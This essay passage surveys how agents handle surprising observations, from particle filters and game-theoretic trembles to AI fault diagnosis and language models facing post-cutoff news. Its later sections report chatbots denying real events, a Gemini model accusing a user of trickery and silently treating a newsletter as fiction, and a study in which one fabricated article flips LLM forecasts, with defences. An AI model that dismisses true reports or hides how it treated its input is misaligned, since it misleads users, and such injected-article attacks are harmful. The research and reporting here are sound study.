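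Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria*, explain why these equilibria have been hard to compute. The direct method gives every action a minimum probability and solves the resulting equations, but an exact answer generally requires a minimum too small for ordinary solvers to handle. A later method avoids such small numbers but does not scale to large games. Faster algorithms, which repeatedly work through the game tree, kept the minimum probabilities fixed and so found only approximate equilibria of a perturbed game.

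Bernasconi and colleagues' own algorithm also works through the tree, but it forces the players to give every action some probability and smooths the payoffs so that each intermediate game has a single equilibrium. It gradually removes both changes. They prove that it converges to a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if the smoothing disappears faster than the forced probabilities. In tests on poker-like games, they measured how much players could still gain by acting differently, averaged over all information sets, including those that good play never reaches. The algorithm beat leading Nash algorithms on this measure by orders of magnitude. However, it needs a complete description of the game, so it can't prepare an agent for something its designers left out.

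### When no hypothesis survives

An agent can also keep several explanations in mind while it is running. Many robots locate themselves with a particle filter, a program that stores a large number of guesses, called particles, about where the robot is. After each movement, it does three things:

1. It moves every particle the way the robot meant to move, with a little random error.
2. It weights each particle by the probability of the latest observation if the robot were there.
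3. It draws a new set of particles from the old ones, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose all 1,000 of the patrol robot's particles are in the left-hand corridor, and its camera model assigns probability zero to seeing the right-hand image from there. Every particle then gets a weight of zero. The filter turns the weights into probabilities by dividing each one by their total, which here gives 0/0.

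This can happen even if the robot's model allows for the surprise. Suppose the random error in the first step includes a wrong turn with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the 1,000 particles makes the wrong turn is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so if the motor does slip, the filter will usually have no particle in the right place. Cromwell's rule keeps zero probabilities out of the model, but approximating the model with a limited number of particles reintroduces them.

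Allowing for camera errors prevents the division by zero but can hide the problem. If the camera misreads a sign one time in a million, every particle in the left-hand corridor gets a weight of 0.000001. Rescaling returns each particle's probability to 0.001, and the robot continues as before. Only the total weight before rescaling shows that the observation was unlikely, so a well-designed filter has to monitor that total.

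A standard repair is to replace some particles with new ones in random places. The textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* describes a version that compares a short-term average of the unscaled weights with a long-term one. When the short-term average is lower, the filter replaces a fraction of the particles equal to

1 − short-term average / long-term average.

If the average weight is 0.1 for recent observations and 0.5 over the long term, it replaces 80% of the particles. In a building with 50 equally large corridors, about 16 of the 800 new particles would land in the right-hand corridor, and after the next similar image, copies of those 16 would make up most of the particles.

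Scott Lenser and Manuela Veloso proposed another repair, sensor resetting, in 2000. It places the new particles where the robot would be likely to see what it has just seen. This method needs far fewer particles, but a single bad image can move the robot's estimate of its position to the wrong place.

| Response | What it assumes went wrong | What it continues to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old particles | The camera, once | Past movements and the map |
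| Add random particles | Some rare, unexplained movement | The camera and the map |
| Reset from the sensors | The robot's estimate of its position | The camera and the map |

Adding random particles treats the surprise as a tremble, because the robot keeps its model of normal movement and adds a rare large error. Sensor resetting is closer to the model-fault explanation, since it discards what the robot had concluded from its earlier movements. But both methods correct only the robot's estimated position, not the map. If the map has the two corridors swapped, either method will move the particles to the corridor that matches the image on the map, and the robot will probably get another surprising observation at the next junction.

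### Unexpected moves by partners and pedestrians

A program that plays Hanabi can run out of hypotheses in the same way. It has to guess its own cards from the moves of a partner who can see them. It can list the hands it might hold and keep only those that would have led a partner following an assumed policy to make the observed move.

Suppose the program might hold hand A, B or C, all equally likely. It assumes that its partner would give a red hint on seeing A and a blue hint on seeing B or C, so a blue hint rules out A. If the partner discards a card instead, that rules out all three hands.

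The program can avoid this by assuming that its partner makes a random move 1% of the time. With ten possible moves, the partner would then discard with probability 0.001 whichever hand it saw, so the program treats the discard as a tremble and still considers all three hands equally likely. The result changes if the program also allows a 1% chance that its partner follows a different convention and discards only on seeing C. The probability of a discard is then about 0.011 with hand C and 0.001 with each of the others, so the program becomes 85% sure that it holds C. As with Ann's moves in the centipede game, a small probability of a different kind of player can outweigh a small probability of a slip.

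These surprises can come from a partner that is playing well. In 2019, Adam Lerer and colleagues developed agents for the card game Hanabi. The agents start from a shared policy and search for better moves during the game, assuming that the other players stick to that policy. If both players search, both depart from the shared policy, and each will misread the other's moves unless it also works out what the other's search would have found.

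Garrido-Merchán describes the beliefs in a sequential equilibrium as the output of a belief filter that tracks the players' actual policy. The two match exactly in states that the policy reaches. In other states, the filter needs an additional rule, such as Kreps and Wilson's limit of trembles. The monograph also mentions off-belief learning, which interprets past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. If that policy picks moves at random, every legal move has positive probability, but the players can communicate less through conventions.

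Robots that move among people often use a softer model, in which a person usually takes the most useful action but may take any other. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(β × value of the action),

where β plays the same part as λ in McKelvey and Palfrey's error model. Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a robot should treat β as its confidence in the model and keep re-estimating it from what the person does.

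Suppose a robot expects a pedestrian to walk straight to a door, and its model says that swerving would cost the pedestrian 4. The robot is 99% sure that β is 2 and gives a 1% chance to β being only 0.1. The pedestrian swerves:

| | Chance of a swerve if β = 2 | Chance of a swerve if β = 0.1 | Belief that β = 0.1 | Forecast of a swerve at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.03% | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
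| After one swerve | 0.03% | 40% | 92% | 37% |

The robot should now leave much more room on that side. It does not need to work out why the pedestrian swerved. The cause may have been a puddle that the robot's sensors can't detect. If the pedestrian then walks straight for five steps, the robot again assigns a higher probability to its model being reliable.

The robot keeps its theory of where the person wants to go, as it would after a tremble, but stops relying on the theory's forecasts, as it would after finding a fault. But it never learns about the puddle, so the next pedestrian will surprise it in the same place.

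### Finding out what failed

Filters and wider forecasts help a robot keep operating, but they don't identify what went wrong. Researchers have recently tried to automate that diagnosis.

Natan and colleagues look for failed actions. They use an agent's policy and a simulator of its environment to give a record of the agent's observations a consistency score between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the agent could not have produced the record by following its policy in the simulator. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the diagnosis program has to find the cause of the low score.

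Detecting a failed action can be straightforward in a deterministic environment. The program runs each action in the simulator and compares the result with what the agent observed next, and any mismatch points to a failed action. Chance makes detection harder because an odd result may just be bad luck. Faults that come and go also make it harder because the program has to consider at every step both that the fault occurred and that it didn't, which gives 1,024 combinations after only ten steps.

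Natan and colleagues provide thousands of recorded runs so that others can measure the accuracy of diagnosis programs. The runs come from seven standard test environments, including the video games Pong and Breakout. At each step of a run, a known fault may replace the policy's chosen action with another one. The fault is permanent if the probability of replacement is 1 at every step.

Their definition assumes that the simulator is correct, so an impossible record always counts as a tremble, meaning a failed action, and never as a sign that the model is wrong. If someone had moved a wall after the simulator was built, the record might also score 0, and a program using this definition would wrongly classify it as a wheel failure.

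*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for testing whether an agent failed because of a flaw in its model or training, or because no agent could have succeeded. AIProbe generates thousands of varied tasks in a simulator and gives each one to a planning program that does not use the agent's model. When the agent fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner succeeds and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

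Mehta and colleagues report how many errors the tool finds, not what share of its verdicts are correct. They also tested agents with deliberate defects, which allows a rough check. Some lacked important information, some had learned from a badly specified reward, and some had both problems. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, show how often each agent failed a task that the planner could solve.

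| Domain | Original agent | Missing information | Faulty reward | Both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Three agents sharing out landmarks | 1% | 47% | 34% | 91% |
| Flappy Bird, a video game | 20% | 61% | 56% | 49% |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In three of the domains, the defective agents fail far more often than the original agent, as would be expected if AIProbe is detecting their defects. In the aircraft domain they fail less often, so the failure count there is weak evidence of whether an agent's model is sound.

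In the lava domain, comparison with a planner showed that the original agent failed only on tasks that had no solution, which on average made up 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks. An engineer who blamed the agent for these failures would have tried to retrain it unnecessarily.

The verdicts depend on the planner, however. When its main search fails, AIProbe runs a more thorough one to confirm that the task is impossible. In a large environment, any search may have to stop early, and a difficult task can then look impossible. The tool also doesn't identify which part of the agent's model is wrong. And because the planner and the agent both work in the simulator, the tool can't detect differences between the simulator and the real building.

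### News from after the training data ends

Language models regularly face a version of this problem because people keep using them long after the cutoff, the date when their training data ends. A model may treat true reports as impossible, even though it gives every possible text some positive probability and so no piece of news is strictly impossible for it.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, describes an example. While working on a script, the model described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologised for its "complete error" but then said that April 3, 2025 was only about a year away, still treating 2024 as the current year.

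Another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, shows that a model can give the correct date and still treat past events as hypothetical. The model was reviewing a document that cited articles from January and March 2025. It gave the current date as April 3, 2025, but suggested that the document might be a scenario set in the future and advised the user to describe the events of January and March as possibilities.

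Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, had similar trouble. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only to 2024 and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first used it without an internet connection. It would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it had access to live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

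*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less obvious version of the same response. The writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and went on to edit it. A user who saw only the edited text might not have known this.

The models' explanations are largely similar to the robot's. A wrong clock, like a misread sign, is a small error that leaves the model's picture of the world intact. If the observation is a trick or fiction, the fault lies with its source. Gemini 3 did not conclude that its own picture was out of date until it saw live information.

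Training data could plausibly explain these mistakes. If a model's training data ends in 2024, any text in it that describes events in 2025 must be a forecast, fiction or an error. A model that learns to draw this conclusion is right about all of its training data and goes wrong only when people use it in 2025. In a discussion of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one reader suggested another possible cause of Gemini's tendency to assume that it was being tested. People who try to take control of a language model often do so by convincing it of strange things about its situation, so training it to resist them might also make it resist strange things that are true. No one has tested these explanations against each other in these cases.

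### Searching before answering

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots about the capture that morning. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the chatbot also suggested that the confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media.

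Claude started in much the same way. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude said it had no information about such an event, and that the event had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. Claude then searched for recent news, found ten sources and summarised what had happened. The two chatbots had a similar gap in their knowledge but differed in whether they checked.

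*Wired* regarded the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with old training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes them instead to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR's explanation seems right, although there was also much more news to find by January 5.

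Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it. It should have used more, because an out-of-date model particularly needs to check claims that look false to it.

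### What the measurements show

These cases come from individual users and journalists, so they don't show how common the problem is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests many models with questions about dated events and estimates each model's cutoff from the point where its answers get worse. The share of questions about later events that models declined to answer ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Admitting ignorance is a good response to a question about something the model has never heard of, but models that don't do so often answer from old information. In an example from *LLMLagBench*, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, though he died in March of that year.

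The 99% figure also shows that a model can do well on one test and badly on a closely related one. The benchmark consists of factual questions with no accompanying material, whereas the forum users had problems with Gemini 2.5 when they gave it material from 2025. A model can respond that it doesn't know what happened in 2025 and still misread a document from that year.

Models can also perform worse when given a date that is too early. The hidden instructions that come with Meta's Llama models include a training cutoff of December 2023 and the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changes the current date and measures the effect on standard tests. With a date in 1941, Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, and with one in 1963 it lost 20.8 points on a test of following instructions. Much of the loss came from refusals, some of which cited an invalid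 date. The model's instructions contradicted each other because they placed the present before the end of its training data.

Changing the stated cutoff to 1900 made the instructions consistent again, although they were now further from the truth. The loss on the knowledge test disappeared, and the loss on the other test fell to 5.2 points. So the model was reacting mainly to the contradiction, not to the old date. Four other model families also received a cutoff and a date, but none lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy.

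Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested whether models can tell true news from false when both are too recent to be in their training data. They used five models from different companies as forecasters, and first confirmed that without access to news the models had no information about 20 events from 2026. When the researchers asked whether articles were fabricated, the models flagged the fabricated ones, but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

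The models called much real news fake when asked about it, but these doubts had little effect on their forecasts, which they made without being asked whether the news was real. With a single fabricated article among the news they read, the models reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. A genuine article in the same position changed a forecast only a third as often.

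Using the doubts to filter the news protects forecasts from some attacks, but it also removes genuine articles. Zhang and Stadie had a model remove suspicious articles before the forecaster read them. This stopped the attack with a single invented article, but a genuine article with one altered figure got through. They then added a second defence, which splits the news into separate batches, makes a forecast from each and reports the median. The combination withstood up to four false articles but failed against sixteen. When there was no attack, it changed 29% of the forecasters' decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine news.
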